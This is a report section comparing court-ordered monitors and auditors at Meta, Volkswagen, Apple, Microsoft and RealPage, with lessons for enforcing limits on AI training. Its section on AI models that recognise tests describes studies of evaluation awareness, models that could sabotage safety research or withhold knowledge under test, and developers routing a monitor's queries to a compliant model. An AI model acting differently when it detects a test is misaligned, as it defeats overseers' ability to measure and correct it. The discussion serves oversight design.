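The same appeals court revived the case before Kelly in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Two months later, a judge paused the constitutional suit because the revived case would probably decide it, according to Mealey's' *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025). The government answers that Meta negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders, as quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In mid-November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the court alone has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

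By then the two sides had spent three and a half years arguing about who may change the order. To avoid a similar delay, an order that restricts training would need to specify what happens when the assessor reports a serious gap, and who decides.

### The 2026 judgment on minors

State attorneys general have since negotiated more precise terms with Meta. On 26 August 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, entered a consent judgment settling their lawsuit, which accused Meta of harming young users. Meta denies the accusation. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the settlement, which is worth about $17 billion, though part of that depends on what Meta's competitors do. Most of the obligations last ten years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

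Like an earlier settlement over housing advertisements, under which an outside reviewer checked Meta's software, the agreement sets numerical limits. They restrict how often Meta's age assurance methods, which it uses to work out users' ages, may treat a teenager as an adult. For users aged 13 to 15, a method bought from a vendor may misclassify at most 3% within a year, while methods Meta develops itself may misclassify up to 7% in the first year and 5% in the second. For users aged 16 and 17, the limit is 10% for bought methods. For Meta's own methods, it is 14% in the first year and 10% after that.

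Out of 1,000 users who are really 14, a bought method could therefore classify no more than 30 as adults. An accredited outside tester must check every method each year. The count excludes teenagers who trick the system, so the real number who get through could be higher.

Other targets leave Meta more discretion. The company must build a model that predicts which users are under 13, then set its own "reasonably achievable" target for removing their accounts in the second year. It does the same for the third year and must explain any shortfall to the auditor. This resembles the old problem with attestation, because Meta again helps write the standard it will be judged by.

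Under the deletion rule, Meta may keep the data it collects to determine someone's age only for as long as it needs it for that purpose, and must then delete it within a reasonable period. But it may keep data on children under 13 as far as it needs to in order to develop, train and test the age model. The attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over data that Meta uses solely to detect and remove these children. This protection doesn't cover using the data for advertising, marketing or "algorithmic optimization". So Meta may lawfully use the same records to train one model and not another, and to verify compliance, someone would have to check the training data of Meta's other models as well as that of the age model.

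The independent auditor has the access to start doing this. Meta must give the auditor reasonably relevant, non-privileged information, including raw data, internal documents and communications, as well as access to staff and systems. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices and may communicate directly with the attorneys general. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026) says Meta has to "bring on" the auditor, which leaves open whether the states can veto Meta's choice, as the FTC could with Protiviti.

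Two limits on the auditor could cause problems. Excluding privileged material gives Meta a reason to label documents as legal advice. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that, before approving the deal, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. The auditor's term also ends 120 days after the fifth final report, so if the reports are annual, Meta will have no auditor for roughly the second half of the ten years.

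Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, though nobody he describes thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which won a separate court order against Meta the same month, did not get comparable enforcement terms. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that age assurance requires Meta to collect more personal information from users of all ages, which exposes them to data breaches and government requests. Peter Jackson, a data lawyer, told reporters that the age provisions showed signs of heavy and perhaps hasty negotiation. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the deal, called it a win for Meta. About two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protections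 for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

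## Volkswagen and Apple: disputes over what a monitor may see

Like Meta's new auditor, the monitors at Volkswagen and Apple had broad rights to documents and staff, but not to privileged material. Attorney-client privilege protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects what lawyers prepare for litigation. Both companies used these protections to refuse requests from their monitors. In Volkswagen's original crime, its engineers had defeated inspections in another way, by building cars that behaved differently during a test.

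### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A carmaker can't sell a model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the model meets emissions limits. The carmaker submits results from a published test procedure, in which the car runs through a fixed schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. Engineers therefore know in advance what a test looks like.

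Volkswagen's software detected those conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015. On rollers, a car follows the standard speed schedule while the steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls properly and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Otherwise it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit (Fortune, 2017). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that about 585,000 cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015 contained such software.

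Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, and published the results in 2014. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission or its code, because anyone can get hold of a car and drive it.

The measurements showed that something was wrong but didn't show the cause, and Volkswagen employees misled regulators about it for more than a year. In January 2015 California's air regulator refused to approve the 2016 models with larger diesel engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that those cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees assured the regulator in a presentation on 24 March that the cars did not, and the regulator approved them the next day. Volkswagen confessed to cheating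 with its smaller engines that September. Audi made its last admission about the larger ones in July 2016.

Volkswagen employees also destroyed evidence. Shortly before the company ordered staff to preserve their files, an in-house lawyer suggested that engineers "check" their documents, and several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many. An authority that expects to need an AI developer's training records would be wise to secure copies before it negotiates over a monitor.

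### What Volkswagen could withhold

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017, paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and accepted a monitor for three years. It proposed three candidates, and the Justice Department chose Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. He was to assess whether the company's compliance programme could prevent further fraud and environmental violations. Under the agreement, he was not expected to conduct his own inquiry into the emissions scandal, and he could rely on Volkswagen's internal studies and tests if he had confidence in their quality.

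Thompson appointed one deputy for fraud and ethics and another for emissions. The emissions deputy was an environmental lawyer who had monitored the clean-up of coal ash at the power company Duke Energy. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship*, the team also included specialists in emissions, auditing and risk management, but most of its leaders were lawyers.

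The plea agreement required Volkswagen to give Thompson access to any document, facility or employee he reasonably requested within his mandate. The company could withhold privileged material, or anything it reasonably believed it could not legally hand over, but it then had to work with him to find a solution he accepted. If they found none, he could require the company to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the material in general terms and giving the legal reason for withholding it. The department could then decide whether to ask again.

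According to Failla in *The New York Times Company v. United States Department of Justice*, Volkswagen also had an office that collected and reviewed every document Thompson requested, to protect confidential and privileged information. A monitor in this position can challenge the refusals he knows about, but he can't easily tell whether the company's search missed something.

Thompson did object publicly. His reports under the plea agreement were confidential, but he was also auditor under civil settlements with the federal government and California, which required public reports. When the first public report came out in August 2018, Reuters (2018) reported that he disagreed with some executives' use of privacy and privilege to withhold information about the scandal. His team did not mention the disagreement when it announced the end of the monitorship two years later, so it is unclear from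 the announcement whether he eventually got the information.

Volkswagen's privacy argument may have been legitimate, since the plea agreement required the monitor to respect data protection and labour laws. An AI developer could make the same argument about a training dataset full of personal information, even if an order required it to delete that information. The monitor could avoid some of the difficulty by searching the data on the developer's premises and taking away only the results.

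### What Thompson certified

According to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*, the company announced in October 2019 that the monitorship would last 90 days longer. The extension was meant to let Volkswagen fully test its reforms and adjust them where necessary before Thompson decided whether to certify them. His final public audit, issued in June 2020, found no new violations of the civil settlements, Volkswagen said. On 14 September 2020 he announced that the company had met its commitments.

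Under the plea agreement, Thompson was to certify whether Volkswagen had "reasonably designed and implemented" a programme to prevent and detect violations. Certification would be a judgement about the company's procedures, not a finding that every engine was free of cheating software. The monitorship also excluded Porsche, even though Porsche had sold diesel cars with Audi engines that contained such software.

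For evidence about the cars themselves, the civil settlement required Volkswagen to test them on the road with portable equipment of the kind that had exposed the cheating. The company also agreed to separate the staff who develop cars from those who test and certify them. An order restricting AI training would likewise need checks on particular models and their training records, as well as on the developer's procedures.

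The public had trouble learning the basis for Thompson's conclusions. The New York Times sued for his first confidential report, which ran to 129 pages before notes and appendices and made 32 recommendations. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted copy after the monitorship ended. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The New York Times Co. v. DOJ* (2022), a judge did not order the department until June 2022 to produce the report in accordance with her ruling.

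### Apple's objections to its monitor

Unlike Volkswagen, which had agreed to a monitor, Apple had one imposed by a court. In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found after a trial that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She decided Apple needed a monitor because it had shown little sign of taking the violation seriously. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and a group of states, nominated Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the department, and Cote appointed him that October for two years. Apple could object to the nominees but could not propose its own candidates without the plaintiffs' agreement.

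This made Bromwich more independent of Apple than most monitors are of the companies they check. Apple worried that he was too close to its opponents, whose victory it was still appealing. *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how quickly the relationship broke down.

Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee. Because antitrust was not his field, he also proposed to charge $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer. He billed $138,432 for his first two weeks. The plaintiffs approved his rates, but Apple had to pay them. Apple argued that hourly pay gave him a reason to make the job bigger and longer. Mediation later brought his rate down to $1,000.

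Apple and Bromwich also disagreed about when he could start. Cote had ordered him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple thought he should wait until then to interview its senior people. He asked to interview directors within six days. When Apple's lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and to the board, urging them to deal with him directly rather than through outside lawyers. After Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship, Bromwich wrote a statement defending his work, and the plaintiffs filed it with their own arguments. Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him, and she refused.

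In February 2014 the appeals court declined to suspend the monitorship but held the plaintiffs to a narrow reading of its scope. Bromwich could assess whether Apple had an appropriate compliance programme and how it told employees about the programme, but he could not investigate whether those employees were obeying the law. He could request only documents and interviews relevant to his assessment.

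The court let the monitor stay in May 2015, but it criticised him for filing his statement through one side. It called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". One of the three judges, Jesse Furman, added that Apple shared the blame. Cote had set up a quick procedure for objections, but Apple mostly let its grievances build up instead of using it, and raised the 90-day question with her only when the 90 days were almost over.

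The limit on Bromwich's role would defeat the purpose of a monitor for a training restriction. Under similar terms, a monitor could read an AI developer's rules on training data but could not check whether engineers had followed them when they trained a particular model.

### What Apple kept from Bromwich

In *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, Bromwich (2015) gives his account of two years of negotiation over access. He had recommended that Apple systematically assess where its businesses risked breaking antitrust law. Apple carried out an assessment but, citing privilege, refused to write down the results or tell him its conclusions. He agreed instead to be told how the assessment had changed the compliance programme. Apple then denied having promised to link particular changes to the assessment. In July 2015 it sent a letter that, in his view, mostly described changes that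 had other causes. He could not determine whether Apple had followed his recommendation.

Apple also tried to choose which antitrust training sessions Bromwich could observe. Its plan for 2015 allowed him to watch four in person and two on video, and excluded him from three. After months of argument, his team watched six in person and five on video. Apple never let the team see a session for in-house iTunes lawyers because it considered the session privileged. Bromwich particularly wanted to see training for lawyers because Cote had found that Apple's lawyers played a central part in the e-books case.

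Apple's procedures had improved a great deal by then. Bromwich judged them reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations, "at least on paper". But Apple had finished many of them late and gave him no information about whether it had put them into practice, so he couldn't say whether they worked.

Apple also withheld information that reflected well on it. The company resisted Bromwich's requests for basic information about its attention to antitrust risks when it launched Apple Music, and he learned late that it had considered those risks carefully. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding a violation, though it still prevents the monitor from ruling one out.

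Apple had reasonable grounds for some of its caution. It had not consented to the monitorship and faced related antitrust lawsuits. It feared that showing Bromwich its legal analysis would forfeit privilege, and a frank list of its antitrust risks would have helped anyone suing it. Apple also pointed out that Bromwich had conducted more than 100 interviews and that it had adopted nearly all of his more than 100 recommendations. It said it had asserted its rights in good faith and that the few delays came from taking time to get the new procedures right.

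When the two years were up, neither the Justice Department nor Apple asked for an extension. The department said Bromwich had spent time and money dealing with Apple's resistance, but it gave more weight to how much the programme had improved. It could also still demand information directly from Apple. In *United States v. Apple Inc*, Cote (2015) agreed to let the term end, writing that Apple had "entirely revamped" its antitrust compliance because of her order and the monitorship.

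The department was also reassured that Apple's internal antitrust compliance officer would stay for at least three more years. As an employee, she could see privileged material that Bromwich could not. But Bromwich doubted her independence, because she reported to Apple's chief compliance officer and management set her pay. An AI developer's own compliance staff would be in much the same position, since they could read every training log but would depend on the developer for their jobs.

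Bromwich, Apple's monitor, spent most of a year arguing with the company over what he could learn about its risk assessment. Privilege should be less of an obstacle to checking how a model was trained. Engineers and computers produce training logs, code and datasets in the ordinary course of business, and such records do not become privileged just because someone sends them to a lawyer. An order could list the records the developer must hand over and name a neutral lawyer to decide any privilege claims within days.

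### AI models that recognise tests

Even with full access to documents, a monitor would not have caught Volkswagen by testing its cars only on rollers. A monitor who judges an AI model by its answers to test questions faces a similar risk, because many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. A model's result was the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The models achieved between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best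 in each of the three commercial families.

Most of the test transcripts were chats, and many were short quiz questions that are fairly easy to recognise. The researchers measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they change their behaviour. But they cite other experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

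More realistic tests are harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used records of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to recreate the same kinds of task in a simulation. Another AI model played the user and the computer system. When shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

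The models did recognise the most important tests, which gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. When it reasoned before answering, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of these cases, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, Opus was slightly better at identifying the tests. A monitor who only searched the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet was more aware of being tested.

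Suppose a court bans a model from producing a certain kind of image, but the model still produces it in response to 10% of relevant requests in ordinary use. If the model recognises four out of five of the monitor's requests as tests and refuses them all, the monitor will measure a violation rate of only 2%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Tests of whether a model has lost knowledge have the same problem, since a model may withhold an answer it still has.

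A developer could also cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did. The simplest method would be to identify requests from the monitor's account and send them to a different, compliant model. The monitor could guard against this by testing the model without warning through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from a copy of the weights the developer says it is using. Outsiders can do some of this without the developer's cooperation, as Offlimits did with its screenshots of Grok, but not with a model that the developer uses only internally.

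Access to a model's internals would also help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal signals of each of the six models studied. A monitor could use a similar tool to identify which test questions a model processes as tests, then make them more realistic. But both this and the British institute's method require records of real use, which a developer may refuse to share, citing customer privacy. Without them, the monitor would be less likely to notice if the model behaves differently under test.

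## Microsoft and Meta: experts who checked software

Lawyers led most of the monitors' work at Volkswagen and Apple. In the Microsoft and Meta cases, technical specialists tested what the company's software or manuals produced instead of judging its compliance programme.

### Microsoft's technical committee

In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. The judgment that ended the government's case in November 2002, as published by the Department of Justice, required Microsoft to disclose to other companies the programming interfaces that its own middleware, such as its web browser, used to work with Windows. Microsoft also had to license its communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers follow when they exchange messages with Microsoft's server software. A competitor with an accurate description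 of those rules could write server software that worked with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's own.

It takes a programmer to tell whether such a description is complete, so the judgment set up a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could serve, and members could not work for either for two years afterwards. In November 2002 the government asked the court to appoint members, and Edward Stritter's nomination followed in January 2003, according to the archive of filings in Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*. Stritter joined Franklin Fite and Harry Saal. Saal had founded a company that made tools for inspecting network traffic.

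Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its Redmond campus. The members could hire engineers and other staff at Microsoft's expense, with the plaintiffs' approval. They could interview employees, copy documents and study the source code of Windows if they signed a confidentiality agreement. They also attended two-day meetings in Redmond where, according to the Department of Justice, Microsoft reported on matters such as staff training and how it tracked complaints. The committee reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to tell them at once if it suspected a violation.

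The judgment barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings as evidence in court and barred its members from testifying. To prove a violation, the plaintiffs would have needed to gather the evidence again by other means. Such a rule may make engineers more willing to talk, but it would seriously hamper enforcement of a training restriction, because the only proof of a violation may be in records that no outsider except the monitor has seen.

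### Testing the protocol documents

Problems with the protocol documents appeared early. Microsoft had to replace their electronic-book format with one that was easier to navigate. It also changed the licensing programme in response to the committee's comments, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft, DoJ Resolve Latest Antitrust Dispute*, which put the number of licensees at 19.

The committee tested the documents in two ways. Its engineers tried to write working software from them, as a licensee would have to, and had trouble wherever a document left something out. They also compared the documents with how Windows behaved. They logged each error or gap as a "technical documentation issue" for Microsoft to fix.

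The Department of Justice told the court that these efforts had "reached a watershed" by May 2006. Microsoft would rewrite the documents, and the plaintiffs needed more time to supervise the work. The protocol part of the judgment was due to expire in late 2007. Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft* reported a request to extend it to late 2009, with an option for the government to seek three more years, which Microsoft agreed not to oppose. According to the Department of Justice, the modified judgment also extended the committee members' terms and required Microsoft to keep a named executive, Robert Muglia, in charge of the rewriting. This requirement made it harder for a reorganisation to leave no one responsible.

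The rewriting took years. A status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008) describes monitoring by the committee and Craig Hunt, a technical expert for California and other states, after Microsoft had delivered the last main set of documents. Microsoft still had to supply "system documents", which explain how several protocols work together in complicated situations. The committee then moved its engineers from writing test software to reading the documents, and they began finding issues faster, so a rising count did not mean that the documents were getting worse. Anyone judging an AI developer by the number of faults a monitor reports would also need to know how hard the monitor had looked.

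In 2009 the parties agreed to another extension because the committee needed more time to check the rewritten documents and make sure Microsoft corrected them. The judgment expired in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began. The committee could show that the documents were inadequate, but it could not make Microsoft produce good ones quickly. Without the extensions, its work would have ended before the documents were finished.

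The committee's engineers checked whether Microsoft's documents were complete by trying to build software from them. A similar test could also work for AI. An engineer who tries to repeat part of a training run from the developer's training record will soon discover whether something is missing.

In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta ordered in 2025 that a technical committee help the government carry out remedies that include making Google share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing.

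### Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements

Meta's case concerned a system that learns from data. In August 2018 an official at the US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. The government sued in June 2022. It alleged that Meta let advertisers choose audiences by traits such as race and sex, and that Meta's algorithms also used such traits to determine who saw an advertisement. A landlord could aim an advertisement at everyone in a city and still reach mostly white people, because the software predicted they were more likely to click.

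Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. More importantly, it agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, software that narrows the difference between the audience eligible to see a housing advertisement and the audience that sees it.

Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains how it works. Whenever Meta can show someone an advertisement, the eligible advertisements compete in an automatic auction. Each advertisement's score depends on the advertiser's bid, the person's predicted likelihood of responding and the advertisement's quality. Meta already adjusted these scores with a multiplier that stops advertisers from spending their budgets too quickly, and the new system changes the same multiplier. Once enough people have seen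 a housing advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience. If women have received too few of the views, for example, it changes the multiplier to raise the advertisement's chance of winning auctions that would correct the shortfall. It repeats this process throughout the campaign.

Meta trained this system by reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error which adjustments reduced the gap. The system receives only group totals for race and sex, not any individual's data, and Meta adds random noise to those totals to protect privacy.

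### The agreed metrics

The Justice Department and Meta took until January 2023 to agree on how much the system had to achieve. They defined an advertisement's variance as half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

variance = ½ × Σ |p − a|

Here p is a group's share of the potential views and a is its share of the actual views. Meta calculates variance separately for sex (two groups) and for estimated race or ethnicity (four groups).

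Suppose a landlord's advertisement has these figures:

| Group | Share of potential views | Share of actual views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 61% | 6 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| African American | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 12, and the formula halves that total to give a variance of 6%. It halves the total because each misplaced view counts twice, once in the group that gained it and once in the group that lost it. If the advertisement had 1,000 views, 60 would have had to go to people in other groups to match the eligible audience.

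The targets apply to coverage, the percentage of advertisements whose variance is no higher than a given limit. The advertisement in the example would meet the 10% limit but not the 5% limit. For estimated race, Meta had to bring at least 69.7% of advertisements within the 10% limit by April 2023, 74.0% by August and 80.1% by December. The December targets applied for the rest of the settlement. Targets were slightly stricter for advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and advertisements with fewer than 300 views did not count.

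If Meta ran 1,000 qualifying housing advertisements, 199 could exceed the 10% limit for race, by any amount, without breaking the agreement. A court or regulator would have to decide whether such an allowance is acceptable before applying the same approach to an AI model. The allowance may be better suited to advertisements, whose audiences vary by chance, than to a ban on using a particular dataset.

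### How Guidehouse checked the results

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the figures. Meta proposed the firm and the Justice Department consented. Appel (2023) reported that Meta had hired it. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to give Guidehouse and the government any information needed to verify compliance, and the court would settle disputes over access.

Meta submitted a compliance report every four months. It also sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing advertisement, giving the start and end dates, a scrambled identifier, and the numbers of potential and actual views in each group. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) describes how the firm used these numbers to calculate each advertisement's variance and then the coverage.

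Its answers matched Meta's exactly, to one decimal place. These were the results for advertisements with at least 300 views:

| Measure | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

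Guidehouse had also verified compliance for the earlier part of 2023. Recalculating the results this way would expose bad arithmetic or a false headline figure, but not a wrong number in Meta's table, because Guidehouse started from that table.

Guidehouse could not check the table against records of individual views. Meta does not store users' race, and it assembles the full eligible audience for an advertisement only briefly before taking a sample, because storing it would take too much space. Guidehouse therefore created synthetic data for ten million users and 10,000 housing advertisements over ten days, giving each user a surname, a location, a sex and a number of views. Meta ran this data through its own software and returned the results, so Guidehouse could compare them with the right answers, which it already knew, without reading Meta's source code.

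One test checked whether Meta's sampling was biased. Meta measures an eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 of the audience's members, and a biased sample could make the audience look more like the people who saw the advertisement. Meta and Guidehouse each drew 30 samples from the invented users for every advertisement. Women made up 56.66% of the full audience and of both sets of samples. Guidehouse calculated coverage for race at the 5% limit as 53.48% with the full audience and 52.87% with Meta's samples, so in this test sampling made Meta look slightly worse than it was.

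Guidehouse also examined how Meta estimates race. The method uses census statistics on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. Meta assigns a person to a group if that probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse used 60% instead and left out Meta's privacy noise, coverage at the 5% limit fell from 54.06% to 52.20%, while coverage at the 10% limit rose from 78.61% to 80.54%. Each change is nearly as large as the two points by which Meta had beaten its 5% target for race in late 2023. Guidehouse accepted the 50% rule because regulators and researchers commonly use it, but a company close to a target could gain from choosing such a setting itself.

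### Errors that came to light

When Meta looked into the results of the synthetic test, it found that its sampling software had been returning too few users, Guidehouse reported in March 2024. The software was supposed to return at least three-quarters of the requested sample almost every time, but in late November and December 2023 it did so for only 89.8% of samples. Meta had sampling data only for those weeks, so Guidehouse extrapolated from them to estimate the effect over the whole four months. It concluded that Meta had still met its targets. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024, and the new one worked as expected.

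The next report revealed that Meta had excluded housing advertisements from the calculation if advertisers had also labelled them with another restricted category, such as jobs or credit. Guidehouse added them back and found that Meta still met every target. The original comparison had shown no difference between Meta's results and Guidehouse's because both had left out the same advertisements. A monitor could make the same mistake by testing every training dataset on a list without establishing that the list was complete.

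When data were missing or doubtful, Guidehouse counted every affected advertisement as a failure at both limits and recalculated coverage. In the October 2024 report, this lowered Meta's result for race at the 10% limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%, so Guidehouse could reach its conclusion without knowing the true figures. This method works only when a company beats its target comfortably and the monitor knows how many items are doubtful.

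### What Guidehouse took on trust

Guidehouse relied on Meta for the counts of real views. It supplied synthetic data to test Meta's software, which gave correct answers when Meta ran it on that data. Guidehouse still had to assume that the same software, with the same settings, had processed the real advertisements. Meta disclosed during the March 2024 review that the settings had differed, with samples of 5,000 users in the synthetic test and 6,000 in ordinary operation. The difference was harmless, and nothing in the reports suggests that Meta was cheating. But Meta always knew when Guidehouse was testing its software, so the method could not have ruled out deliberate cheating of the kind Volkswagen practised.

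Guidehouse also accepted Meta's statement that its real sampling process did not use demographic information, and its explanation of why some counts by race did not match counts by sex. The firm's job was to verify compliance with the agreed metrics, not to question choices that the government and Meta had already written into their agreement, such as the use of samples and the privacy noise. It could still examine how those choices affected the results.

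Meta's duty to provide all necessary information could not solve the main problem, because Meta did not keep the individual records. An order restricting AI training would therefore need to require the developer to preserve its training records from the start.

### Whether the metric measured the right thing

A company can also meet a target without achieving its purpose. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System by buying advertisements, using only tools available to any advertiser (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They found that the system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, describes the problems the researchers found as structural deficiencies in its explainer, *Evaluating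 Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025).

Part of the problem is that the settlement counted views instead of people. Suppose an eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows an advertisement once each to 500 men and ten times each to 50 women. Each group gets 500 views, so the variance is zero, even though ten times as many men as women have seen the advertisement. Meta could also reduce variance by showing the advertisement to fewer men and no more women. Guidehouse's figures could be correct in both cases, because the firm had no mandate to check whether more people were learning about housing.

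The researchers' work is a useful check on Guidehouse's because they did not need Meta's permission or its internal data. Neither could have replaced the other, since the researchers could measure the effect on advertisers and audiences, while Guidehouse could examine figures for all of Meta's qualifying housing advertisements.

According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023. Guidehouse's reports covered only housing advertisements.

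The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering May to August 2024. Five more four-month periods finished before the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, but the department last updated the page in January 2025, so the list doesn't show whether Guidehouse checked them. After the settlement ends, its terms no longer require Meta to meet the targets or have anyone verify its results. Meta may keep the system running, but the published figures can't show how well it works without outside checks.

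### Why the experts could check these orders

The Microsoft and Meta orders both concerned something experts could test directly. Microsoft's engineers had written the rules that Windows followed, so the committee could read the code, observe the software and compare both with the documents. At Meta, the parties had agreed on a formula and a passing mark before Guidehouse began, so two competent teams with the same table would get the same answer without having to decide whether a compliance programme was "reasonable".

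Some training restrictions can work the same way. If an order limits how often a model may produce a certain kind of image, the parties can agree on the test requests, the method for judging the images and the highest acceptable rate. A monitor can then run the test and publish the result. The monitor would still have to guard against models that recognise tests.

A ban on using certain data is different, because good results do not show what data went into training. The government had complained that Meta's algorithms used information related to race and sex, but Meta designed its new system to reduce variance "no matter the cause of that variance". Meta could have met every target while still training the models that predicted people's responses on that information, with the new system correcting their effects afterwards. Guidehouse's table would have looked the same if Meta had met the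 targets by training those models without the information.

To check whether a training run complied with the restrictions, a monitor would need the record of that run. Reading the code could often show whether Microsoft had complied, but an AI developer can run the same training program on permitted data one day and prohibited data the next.

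## RealPage: a monitor for a restriction on training data

The monitor's duties in the RealPage case include checking what data the company used to train its models. RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies to the case. They alleged that RealPage harmed competition and renters by using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to each of them. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025), and it committed to changes it had already made to its software.

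### How the software uses data

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes three RealPage products. Two, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, use data from landlords' property management software, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The third uses data that a landlord types in.

AI Revenue Management contains three models. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. AI Supply I and AI Supply II both predict whether a tenant will renew an expiring lease. AI Supply I is used before the landlord has approved a new rent, and AI Supply II is used afterward. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand in the building.

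Competitors' data can affect a recommended rent when RealPage trains a model and at runtime, when the software applies the trained model to a particular building. Suppose a model learns from old leases across the country that few people apply for apartments in December. When a landlord in Denver wants a price, the software applies that pattern to the landlord's own vacancies without using the old leases again. If the software also looked up how many apartments a rival had empty that day, it would be using the rival's data at runtime.

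The settlement treats the two stages differently. At runtime, the software may use only public information and the landlord's own confidential data, with two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of history, it may use data from a comparable building in another metropolitan area if the owner has no suitable data of its own. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys it carried out before 30 September 2024.

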